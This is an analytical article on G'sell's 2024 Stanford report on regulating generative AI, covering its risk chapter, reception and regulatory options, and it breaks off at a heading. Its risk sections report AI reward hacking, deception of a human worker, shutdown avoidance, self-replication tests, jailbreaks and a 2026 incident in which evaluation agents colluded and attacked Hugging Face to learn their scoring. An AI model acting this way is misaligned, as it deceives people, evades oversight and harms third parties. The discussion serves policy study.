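# Florence G'sell's "Regulating under Uncertainty": a 2024 survey of ways to govern generative AI

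## The report, how it was made and how it was received

*Regulating under Uncertainty* (2024), by Florence G'sell, surveys how governments, companies and international bodies have tried to control generative AI, artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, sound, video or code. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center, a research centre at Stanford University, published the report, which is about 460 pages long, for policymakers, companies, experts and students. G'sell said the aim was to gather every option then "on the table" into one document, so that countries could learn from one another's attempts.

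G'sell is a French professor of private law. According to the programme for the report's launch, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *A Conversation* (2024), she was a visiting professor at the Center, on leave from the University of Lorraine, and led its Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies. She also held a chair in digital governance and sovereignty at Sciences Po in Paris. She first worked on tort law (the law of compensation for harm), judicial systems and comparative law, and later on online platforms, blockchain and digital policy in Europe and the United States. By June 2026, when she was interviewed for Renaissance Numérique's *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026), she had joined the AI and Society Center at the École normale supérieure and begun studying how insurers might cover the risks of AI. She still led the Stanford programme.

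### From a student course to a second edition

*Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) began as a policy practicum, a course in which students research a current policy question. About thirty students took part in the practicum, which started in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's page for the report credits their work as the starting point. At least one of them, Chris Suhler, stayed on to research American law for the report.

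On 5 March 2024 G'sell gave a talk on the subject at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's seminar *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024). The member states of the European Union had approved the AI Act, a comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, a month earlier. She used the drafting of that law as her case study and compared it with the American approach. The report kept this focus on the EU. In the July 2024 draft, the chapter on national and regional laws devotes about 100 pages to the EU, just under 70 to the United States, fewer than 40 to China, and fewer than 60 to ten other countries combined. G'sell explains that she gave the EU the most space because the AI Act raises many of the basic choices that any regulator must face, since it combines top-down rules with rules drawn up jointly with industry, and covers both the technology and its uses.

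That draft was the first public version. It carries a notice that page and footnote numbers are not final, and it describes the law as of June 2024, though occasional footnotes cover later events, such as Meta's decision in mid-July to withhold a new model from the EU. A revised second edition covers the law up to September 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford FSI*, a stored copy of Stanford's web page, shows a link to a file marked "as of Dec 12", so the Stanford Cyber Policy Center probably kept correcting the text after the launch. In the summary on that page, the Center still calls SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, "pending", although the state's governor vetoed it on 29 September.

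The Project Liberty Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the governance of digital technology, funds G'sell's programme and so paid for the report. G'sell is the only named author, but according to the Center's acknowledgements, others did much of the research. Elliot Stewart studied the technology and the safety practices of the large AI companies. Suhler and Ashok Ayyar, with help from Nikta Shahbaz, covered American federal and state law, and Jiaying Jiang, Jasmine Shao and Sabina Nong covered China. Arpit Gupta covered India and the industry's joint initiatives, Tally Smitas covered Brazil and Ryoko Matsumoto covered Japan. Zeke Gillman covered Canada, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the international negotiations. Keeheon Lee advised on South Korea, and Nathan Levit and Maya Rodriguez finished the Korean and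 Singaporean parts. The acknowledgements list nobody for the EU, which suggests that G'sell wrote that part herself.

Several well-known people in the field commented on the text, including Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the 2021 Stanford paper that introduced the term "foundation model", and Dave Willner, who advised on the industry and had run trust and safety at OpenAI.

### Contents, method and terms

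The report has seven chapters. The first sets out the regulator's dilemma and three broad approaches to it, from self-regulation to binding law. The second explains the technology and its supply chain, the third covers risks, and the fourth describes what companies do about those risks. The fifth and longest surveys the law of the EU, China, the United States and ten other countries. The sixth covers international bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, and the seventh concludes. G'sell told Renaissance Numérique that the chapter on risks was the hardest to write because the subject is so controversial.

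G'sell and her contributors worked from statutes, bills, testimony to legislators, company policies, academic papers and news reports. Relying on documents suits the chapters on law, which study the texts of statutes. It is weaker for the chapter on industry, because a published safety policy shows what a company has promised, and outsiders can seldom check what the company does. G'sell acknowledges in the draft that the leading developers have grown more secretive, partly for safety and partly to protect themselves from competitors and lawsuits.

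For a full review of the state of the technology, G'sell refers readers to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which then existed only as an interim version from May 2024. The draft's own technical chapter mostly supplies definitions, which matter because a law has to state what it applies to.

The draft begins by distinguishing a model from a system. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is one or more models plus whatever else people need to use them, such as a chat window. GPT-4o was a model, and ChatGPT was a system built on it. Often one company makes the model and another makes the system, so legislators have to decide which duties each company has.

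Developers train a model by running a large amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters (internal numbers, often billions of them) until its outputs fit the patterns in the data. Many older AI models only sort things, such as by deciding whether an email is spam or a photograph shows a cat. A generative model uses the patterns it has learned to make new material of the same kind as its training data.

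A general-purpose model is one that people can adapt to a wide variety of tasks. G'sell notes that most writers treat the phrase as a synonym for "foundation model". General-purpose and generative models overlap but are not the same. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, has many uses but does not generate content. Generative adversarial networks, an older technique behind many photo filters, make realistic images but cannot do a wide range of other tasks. A law on generative AI would therefore cover somewhat different products from a law on general-purpose AI. G'sell uses "generative AI" in her title, but she gives much of her attention to the AI Act's rules on models, which use the term "general-purpose AI".

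Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical text. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to do what its developer had tried to prevent, and G'sell gives this as one reason generative AI is hard to regulate. The concern is greatest with open models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, or weights, and the developer cannot take them back once they are released. Meta's Llama was the leading example in 2024, and Mistral and Falcon were others. Defenders of open models hope they will keep a few large firms from controlling the market, and G'sell takes that hope seriously.

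Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The number of operations appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But it measures the computation used in training, and in the draft G'sell calls it an approximate indicator of capability, which people use because there is no agreed test for a "frontier model", meaning one of the most advanced general-purpose models.

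### Reception

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center, which published the report, praises it in *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*. The Center ranks it "among the few studies" to bring the worldwide policy debate into one complete document, and describes it as a "year-long analysis" meant to be a go-to resource.

The Center held the report's launch on 28 October 2024, a month after the veto of SB 1047, and the technology journalist Jacob Ward chaired it. The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024) gives the fullest account. G'sell opened with the question behind the report's title, whether policymakers should wait for scientific agreement about the risks before they act. She called it a very difficult question, then described the case of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself after becoming obsessed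 with a chatbot on Character.AI. She granted that some details were unclear, but took the case to show the need for rules made in advance. She also said that private interests can overshadow risks, and that regulations are often out of date by the time they are final.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who had written SB 1047, said that the bill was meant to reduce risks without hindering innovation, and promised to keep trying. He argued mainly by analogy with social media, which legislators had left alone until researchers were already studying the damage to young people's mental health. He expected little from Washington, saying that Congress had done nothing significant on technology in more than 25 years except pass the law forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok.

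Gerard de Graaf, the EU's senior digital envoy to the United States, made the commercial case for regulation. He argued that predictable rules build consumers' trust, and that a company can follow one set of rules across 27 countries in Europe but faces a different law in each state in America. G'sell has since taken up the same point, telling Renaissance Numérique in 2026 that it is her "go-to argument" in Silicon Valley.

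Janel Thamkul, deputy general counsel at the AI company Anthropic, argued for transparency and public feedback as ways to make AI systems safer. She wanted attention to slow, insidious dangers as well as immediate ones, and warned against precautions strict enough to block useful work. The fifth panellist was Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor and co-director of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. Neither the Center nor The Stanford Daily reported what he argued.

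The panel was friendly, with a legislator whose bill had just failed, an official from the one large jurisdiction with a comprehensive law, and a lawyer from a company that presents itself as safety-minded. According to the published accounts, nobody argued for leaving generative AI to the market or criticised the report.

The report received little press coverage. Besides the student newspaper, the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth* covered it in a news story by Rohini Krishnamurthy, *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*. As the headline suggests, Krishnamurthy presented a survey of options as a warning against delay. She repeated G'sell's points about the shortage of expertise in government and the weakness of voluntary commitments, and gave considerable space to the United Nations and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. She quoted no outside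 experts and raised no objections. She was probably working from the second edition, because she mentions that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had signed the treaty, which they did in September 2024.

The most considered outside judgement of the report comes from *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a research paper that proposes a scheme for classifying AI laws. It cites G'sell repeatedly, on the history of AI governance since 2016, the shift from voluntary guidelines to binding law after ChatGPT, and the danger of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. It calls her report "one of the most detailed accounts to date", but criticises work of this type for putting detailed coverage ahead of conceptual structure, which makes laws hard to compare, and for dating quickly. As a remedy, it assesses five jurisdictions on eleven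 measures, including sanctions, enforcement and consultation of stakeholders.

The first complaint is partly fair. G'sell sorts approaches into types, but she goes through the law country by country and does not score the countries on a common scale. Events bore out the second complaint almost immediately. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the centrepiece of American federal policy in the report. The EU then withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability, which G'sell had also discussed. But a taxonomy can go out of date just as easily. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classifies five texts, including the revoked order and a Canadian bill that also lapsed in January 2025.

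The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists G'sell's *Regulating under Uncertainty* (2024) in its citation library without comment. No government or international body is known to have cited the report, and no journal or newspaper is known to have published a full critical review of it.

In a short blog post, *How do we regulate AI when the future is a moving target?*, harrisonpllc takes G'sell to be recommending flexible rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, and doubts that governments could manage this because they are slow and open to lobbying. This is a rather weak criticism of G'sell, because she raises the same difficulties in the draft, where her main objections to government regulation are missing expertise, regulatory capture and obsolescence. The post also credits her with proposing sunset clauses (expiry dates written into a law) and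 pilot programmes, but neither appears in her introduction or closing observations. Flexible rules make most sense if uncertainty shrinks as data accumulates, and harrisonpllc argues more convincingly that some questions, such as bias in AI systems or the long-run effect on the economy, may stay open indefinitely or become harder.

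## Deciding whether to act before the risks are known

"Regulating under Uncertainty", a July 2024 draft from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, opens with the problem that governments can regulate a new technology too early or too late. G'sell writes that legislators who move against every hypothetical risk may hold the technology back, while those who start too cautiously may miss the chance to steer the industry away from foreseeable harms. She says governments are to some extent "legislating in the dark", and most of the expertise is in the companies they would regulate. Universities led the release of machine-learning models until 2014, but in 2023 companies produced 51 notable models and universities 15.

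Regulating too early and regulating too late both cause problems. Large firms can afford strict rules on training data or testing more easily than small ones, so a hasty law may protect the biggest companies from competition. Laws also become outdated. G'sell gives the example of the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, which fits generative AI so badly that nobody is sure how to apply it. But voluntary restraint had also achieved little by mid-2024. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it, but G'sell found no significant move to comply.

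### Four sources of risk

G'sell groups the risks by source: the limits of the technology, the choices people make in building and using it, conflicts with existing law, and wider effects on the economy, the environment and the future of humanity.

The first technical limit is that language models can produce false content, because they follow learned patterns and have no separate way of checking whether their text is true. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked four models questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% correctly, against 94% for humans, and the largest models tended to do worst. Users can also "jailbreak" a model by manipulating it into breaking its developer's restrictions. Fengqing Jiang and colleagues did so by drawing words as pictures made of keyboard characters. Another limit is misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what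 its designers intended. OpenAI once trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. The last limit is opacity. Developers can see a model's inputs and outputs but cannot explain in detail how one led to the other.

The risks from human choices include crime, weapons, bias and overreliance. G'sell describes a fraud in which criminals cloned an executive's voice and stole $35 million from a Japanese firm. She also cites a Bloomberg analysis of bias in pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Women made up 39% of American doctors and 34% of judges, but only 7% of the doctors and 3% of the judges in the pictures. Overreliance is harder to judge, because the same product can help one user and harm another. In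 a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Other researchers, led by Linnea Laestadius, found users so dependent on Replika that they contemplated self-harm when the company moved some features to a paid version.

The legal conflicts concern privacy and copyright. When Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word such as "poem", it eventually began to reproduce passages from its training data, including people's names, email addresses and phone numbers. Peter Henderson and colleagues got a chatbot to reproduce three and a half chapters of the first Harry Potter book. Unlike with the other risks, much of the uncertainty here is about what the law is, and a court or legislature can settle that without waiting for a scientific discovery.

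The wider effects include market concentration, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. G'sell cites estimates that the computing power for training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. On jobs, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant in a call centre raised the productivity of the least skilled staff by about 35% and barely helped the most skilled. That could narrow the gap between workers, or make experience less valuable to employers. G'sell also includes energy and water use in this group, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

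The grouping is convenient for a survey but loose. G'sell places deception and power-seeking by AI systems in the chapter's part on human decisions, although people worry about them mainly because they might appear without anyone choosing them. Knowing the source of a risk also does little to help a legislator judge how urgent it is.

### How certain the risks are

G'sell's wording distinguishes risks that most people acknowledge but cannot measure well from risks whose existence experts dispute, though she does not use a formal scale of certainty.

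Energy use is one of the acknowledged risks. According to one study G'sell cites, an application like ChatGPT that answers 11 million requests an hour would emit 12,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. According to another, an AI system writing a page of text emits between 130 and 1,500 times less than a person doing the same work. The studies measure different things, so both could be right. Most developers do not publish their emissions from training, which makes the total harder to assess.

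One possible risk is that chatbots could help people make biological weapons. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific background asked chatbots how a non-expert might cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers that might not screen orders carefully. This is alarming, but it does not show how much the chatbots added to what the students could have found with a search engine, or whether anyone could have done the laboratory work. G'sell cites the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which in 2024 found no clear evidence that general-purpose models helped malicious people obtain pathogens more effectively than the internet did. She concludes that people should not exaggerate the danger.

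The disputed risks mostly concern "emergent" capabilities, which appear in large models although smaller ones show no sign of them. If such jumps are real, a developer cannot predict what the next model will be able to do. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score models. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns credit only when it gets all ten right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed on about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰), and one that does so 95% of the time will succeed on about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The underlying skill has improved gradually, but the scores make the improvement look sudden. This is a good reason to distrust some graphs, but it is less reassuring to a regulator, who cares about whether the model can complete the whole task.

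As an example of deception, G'sell describes an experiment before GPT-4's release in which the model pretended to be visually impaired so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. She also cites CICERO, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy honestly, but it planned false alliances to leave other players undefended. These cases show that AI systems can deceive people, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary use, since one was a deliberate test and Diplomacy rewards betrayal.

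The evidence on power-seeking was thinner. Researchers at Anthropic found that some models tended to discourage developers from switching them off and favour acquiring resources. G'sell calls such findings preliminary. Another team, led by Megan Kinniment, tested whether four simple agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could earn money, buy computing power and copy themselves to new machines. The agents were far from able to do this, but the team would not rule it out for near-future agents.

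Later evidence has shown that some of the risks in this group are no longer hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to the interim assessment, still treats loss of control as a risk on which experts disagree. According to the report, existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also warns that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes safety tests less informative.

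In July 2026, after that assessment appeared, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test. In that respect the incident resembles the boat race, but the agents were far more capable and the victim was a real company. G'sell could reasonably call most risks of agentic systems theoretical in 2024, but unauthorised, coordinated action by AI agents has now happened. The incident does not prove that AI could escape human control permanently.

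### The dispute over existential risk

The most extreme of the disputed risks is that AI more intelligent than people could kill most or all of them. G'sell reports that in May 2023 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined many scientists in signing a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that informed people are worried, but they are weak evidence that the worry is justified. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that whatever goal a system has, understanding and controlling its surroundings will usually help to achieve it. A sufficiently capable system might therefore seek control even if its goal is harmless.

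The sceptics G'sell quotes make two separate objections. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng doubted that AGI was near. LeCun thought machines might one day surpass human intelligence but called fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Emily Bender, a linguist, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, mainly argue that speculation about rogue machines draws attention away from present harms and from the few corporations that control the technology. They could be right even if the long-term danger is real, and a government with enough staff could work on both present harms and long-term risks.

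Part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is over how to define it, so two experts can give different dates while expecting much the same machines. OpenAI defines AGI by whether systems outperform people at most economically valuable work, while IBM defines it by human-level learning, perception and flexibility. Some researchers already applied the term to the models of 2023.

G'sell does not take a side. She ends by observing that an AI system that can perform many tasks is not necessarily self-aware and does not necessarily have a goal opposed to human interests. This is true, but it does not answer Bengio's argument, which depends on neither. The boat-racing agent had no awareness or hostility to its designers, yet it did the wrong thing very effectively. A sceptic would do better to ask whether real systems pursue goals consistently enough for the argument to apply, and whether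 people would fail to stop them.

### The dispute over open models

G'sell treats open models as a trade-off between central and dispersed control. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, although the fix may disrupt products built on the model. When an open model has a flaw, so does every copy, and each user has to install the correction separately. But a fault that somebody later introduces into one copy does not spread to the rest. Outsiders can also examine an open model directly, so more people may find its problems, and smaller firms can build on it without depending on a large supplier.

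Closed models have a clearer advantage in preventing misuse. Their developers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, which the developer of an open model cannot do. Users have repeatedly removed the safeguards from open models. Soon after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022, a group adapted it to make sexually explicit images. Meta published a guide to responsible use with Llama 2 in 2023, and others promptly released an "uncensored" version. The safeguards on closed models can also be removed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents, though OpenAI could have closed their account.

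The relevant risk for policy is the marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate it, and G'sell concludes that nobody could yet say definitively whether open models were more dangerous. That seems right for 2024, but it leaves out that a company can release a model later if it waits, but cannot recall one it has already released. Uncertainty is therefore a better argument for delaying the release of an unusually capable model than for restricting open models in general, since most of them are less capable than others already in circulation.

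### Missing information and missing priorities

Some of the uncertainty comes from AI companies, which warn the public about the dangers of AI while withholding much of what outsiders would need to assess those dangers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it refused to disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used, citing competition and safety. In June 2024, former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies had substantial unpublished information about risks and only weak obligations to share it.

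G'sell accepts that some secrecy is legitimate, because full disclosure could help people misuse a model. She also reports that leading developers have become more transparent, meeting an average of 37 of the 100 measures on a transparency index in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. But companies may have no duty to produce the evidence that a legislator is waiting for.

G'sell's chapter on risks does not rank them or assign probabilities, though she writes in its summary that the most alarming uses include military applications and biological weapons. The chapter covers voice fraud, biased hiring tools and human extinction, but gives a legislator with a small budget little help in deciding which to work on first.

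Experts differ so widely that any estimate of extinction risk would mostly reflect whom G'sell had asked, so it would be unreasonable to expect precise probabilities. But she could have sorted the risks by whether the harm is already happening, whether anyone can repair it, and whether existing law covers it. Sexual deepfakes would rank near the top for harm already happening, and engineered pathogens for harm that is hard to repair. Job losses would be easier to repair, because a government can retrain or compensate people, even if it often does so badly.

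### Whether governments can afford to wait

G'sell's central argument is that governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information", because by then it may be too late to steer AI away from existential or otherwise unacceptable risks. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center kept the sentence unchanged for the second edition. Taken literally, the claim is hard to dispute but settles little, because no government ever has complete information and few opponents of early regulation ask for it. They want governments to wait for better information, and it is difficult to decide how much better it needs to be.

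A rough way to set out the choice is to say that a rule is worth making now if

e × p × H > c

Here p is the probability that the harm occurs before the government would otherwise act, H is the size of the harm, e is the share of it that the rule would prevent, and c is the burden of the rule, including the burden of keeping it if it turns out to be wrong. G'sell's argument depends on H being very large. She does not estimate p, and by warning that bad regulation could be counterproductive, she admits that e might be small and c large.

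The argument for acting early is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and the rule would be easy to reverse. Waiting does less damage if a government can undo the harm later. If the rule is hard to change, acting early may leave a mistake in place, and G'sell warns that rules made now could shape the technology for years. The argument is therefore strong for engineered pathogens and weak for copyright, where courts can award compensation afterwards.

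It also has little to do with harms already visible. At the report's launch, G'sell used the suicide of a boy in Florida to show the need for rules made in advance. But her draft had already described a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot. The press had covered that case in March 2023, so governments already had a warning and did not need to act under deep uncertainty to respond to the danger.

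The argument for acting before the risks are known does not favour any particular rule. Someone who accepts it could support a duty to report accidents, a licence for powerful models or a complete ban. If ignorance is the problem, it makes sense to start with rules that produce information and are easy to reverse, such as disclosure and outside testing. G'sell calls transparency critical because the effects of generative AI are unknown, but she does not use this point to rank the options.

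Bronwyn Howell draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell 2024), which the American Enterprise Institute published three days after G'sell's survey launched, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Managing a risk means knowing the possible outcomes and acting against them. That approach suited older AI, which followed explicit rules, but generative models produce endlessly varied output and enter human systems that nobody fully understands. Rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell accepts that society will suffer some harm as it learns, and prefers rules for specific uses, compensation for victims, and insurance.

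Howell is right that no list of risks will be complete. But many of the harms in G'sell's chapter are foreseeable, including voice fraud and fake pornography. We lack a reliable estimate of how often they will occur, but a rule can reduce them without one. Insurance is also poorly suited to unknown risks, because insurers need some idea of how likely a loss is before they can set a price. They can use caps and exclusions to cover limited losses despite the uncertainty, but no payment makes up for a pandemic. Howell's approach suits frequent harms of moderate size, but doesn't address the irreversible ones on which G'sell's argument depends.

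In the Harvard working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) look for a way to decide whether to regulate when ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails. One of their tools is breakeven analysis, which calculates how probable a harm would have to be to justify a rule, without estimating how probable it is. As an invented example, a rule that costs $1 billion a year and would prevent half of a $1 trillion harm breaks even if the annual chance of that harm is 0.2%. Legislators can then debate whether the true probability is above or below 0.2%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. The method gives little guidance on extinction, because almost any probability justifies almost any rule if the loss is large enough.

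Gibson and Tang also suggest treating regulation as an investment with "real options", in which the government keeps the right to delay, expand, revise or abandon it as evidence arrives. They combine this with the precautionary principle because they think the harm could be nearly existential and policymakers should err on the side of caution. The two ideas can conflict. An investor who cannot recover the money often does best to wait, while the precautionary principle favors acting before damage becomes permanent. A government has to judge whether the rule or the harm would be harder to reverse. The right to revise or abandon a rule is also useful only if legislators are willing to reopen what they have passed.

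Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, build their proposal around that willingness. Legislators often pass a law and leave it alone for five or ten years. Reuel and Undheim think this suits mature industries but not generative AI. They borrow the idea of "adaptive governance" from environmental policy, in which the state imposes binding minimum standards based on current knowledge, monitors the results and keeps revising the standards. Their main example is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators had to add provisions for general-purpose models midway. Reuel and Undheim argue that the law might have been largely ineffective against those models if they had become popular after it was final.

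The example is good, but they overstate the Act's rigidity when they write that it has no provision for updating its threshold for the most powerful models. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. They acknowledge that their own approach has weaknesses, including poor oversight, uncertainty for companies, and regulatory capture. Capture is the most serious, because every revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules and again requires expertise that governments lack.

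Revising rules often does not guarantee that they will follow the evidence. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI after a change of government, not in response to new evidence about the risks.

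## Choosing who makes the rules

A government that decides to act must also choose who writes the rules. In the July 2024 draft published by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, G'sell describes three approaches. Companies can write rules for themselves (self-regulation), officials and companies can write them together (co-regulation), or the state can pass a binding law (government regulation). She treats these as points on a continuum and finds that most countries mix them.

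### Self-regulation

G'sell uses the OECD's definition of self-regulation, in which firms in an industry agree to follow shared rules or principles. An example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to support safety research and identify good practice. It issues no binding standards. G'sell also includes promises that companies make at a government's request. In July and September 2023, leading American AI companies made commitments to the White House, including one to watermark AI-generated content. She calls this "encouraged self-regulation" because the government asked for the commitments but could not enforce them.

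The main arguments for self-regulation are expertise and speed. In February 2023, Microsoft noticed that long conversations with its Bing chatbot were more likely to turn harmful, and it limited their length faster than any legislature could have. G'sell adds that the industry pays to enforce its own standards, and that governments can later build laws on them. The cost argument is weaker than it looks, since the public bears any harm the companies fail to prevent.

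The main weakness of self-regulation is that nobody independent checks whether companies keep their promises. They are competing to build more powerful models, so they are tempted to put performance ahead of safety and to adopt "responsible" policies mainly for their image. G'sell concludes that, at a minimum, an independent authority must inspect what companies do. Such a system would be close to co-regulation, so she in effect rejects pure self-regulation.

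### What companies do in practice

G'sell's chapter on the industry shows that AI companies already make many rules, including some about values. In one method, constitutional AI, people write a list of principles. An AI model uses the list to criticise and revise answers, and the developer trains on the results. Anthropic took the principles for its Claude models from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and rules proposed by other AI labs. It later asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a version, which had 75 principles.

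G'sell objects that the principles may simply be the developers' own, and that a model may fill any gaps in them with its own biases. Consulting the public helps with the first problem, but the company still decides whom to consult and what to do with the answers. OpenAI funded ten outside teams to design ways for the public to influence its models, but did not explicitly adopt any of their tools.

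The most ambitious company rules are "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safety measures if a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The policy defines a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its best model of the time at level 2. Level 3 covers models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic promised not to release such a model if expert testers who tried to misuse it found any meaningful risk of catastrophe. It had not yet defined level 4.

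Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For each area it sets capability thresholds, with measures to prevent theft of the model and restrict what users can do with it. The commitment is looser than Anthropic's, because Google DeepMind says its response will also consider a model's benefits. G'sell writes that OpenAI had not published its own policy. This appears to be a mistake, since OpenAI released a trial version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023.

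These policies work poorly for open models because nobody can undo a release. Google admitted that it could not stop people from fine-tuning its open Gemma models for malicious purposes, but released them anyway, arguing that more capable systems were already available. The decision may well have been right, but Google gave no threshold at which it would have withheld the models.

G'sell finds the policies limited because they are voluntary, do not commit companies to outside scrutiny of their tests, and give little detail about when a company will warn regulators. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called them "underspecified" and not cautious enough. METR, the evaluator that originated the idea, supports such policies but warned that the tests might miss early signs of danger or keep raising false alarms. METR's warning is stronger evidence than a critic's complaint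 because METR had helped companies write the policies.

Competition is another problem, because every developer might accept a delay for safety if its rivals delayed too, but none wants to be the only one waiting. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of OpenAI's board, wrote in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had seen the company from the inside, though they had also left after losing a fight over its leadership. Their argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith, and it is a stronger case for a common rule than for any particular regulator.

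The policies are still worth having because a published threshold gives employees, journalists and legislators a definite standard to hold a company to. But the company runs the tests, decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite the policy.

### Co-regulation

In co-regulation, public authorities help write the standards or enforce them. A government might require companies to join an industry body, or make an industry's own code binding by approving it. G'sell's examples include the code on illegal hate speech that the European Commission agreed with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in 2016. Organisations in different EU countries regularly check the companies' compliance. She also includes the work of NIST, the American standards agency, whose public working group on generative AI had more than 2,500 members. NIST's guidelines are not binding, but she expects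 companies to take them seriously because the companies helped write them.

This approach is attractive because companies contribute technical knowledge while officials look after the public. An outside body can then measure every company's conduct by the same method, which is not possible under any of the scaling policies.

Companies can use their greater knowledge to steer a standard towards what they already do, a risk known as capture. G'sell also warns that most of these arrangements produce no binding rules and no reliable way to make companies keep their word. A bad arrangement could be worse than open self-regulation, because it gives the companies' preferences the appearance of public approval.

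### Government regulation

Government regulation means a binding law with some means of enforcing it. Its biggest advantage over the alternatives is that the state can demand information companies would rather keep private. G'sell points to the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to give internal data to researchers approved by national regulators. She suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which independent researchers would examine models in a secure environment.

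The objections are the same ones that make early action risky: a lack of expertise, obsolescence and costs that favour large firms. G'sell also cites a paper by Neel Guha and colleagues on "regulatory misalignment", in which a law fails to address the harm it targets or creates conflicts between its own aims. They studied disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found such problems in all four. For example, requiring developers to publish their training data would help transparency but could expose people's private information.

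Binding law does not remove the danger of capture either. In Canada, Andrew Clement examined the government's list of meetings about its AI and privacy bill and found that 216 of the 253 stakeholders, about 85%, came from business. Ministers therefore heard the concerns of business most often, though this does not prove that business got what it wanted. Other industries can push back. The British government dropped a proposal to let AI developers mine copyrighted works for commercial purposes in February 2023, after the music and publishing industries objected. Capture is probably more likely where the people at risk are numerous and unorganised.

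### Why large companies ask for licences

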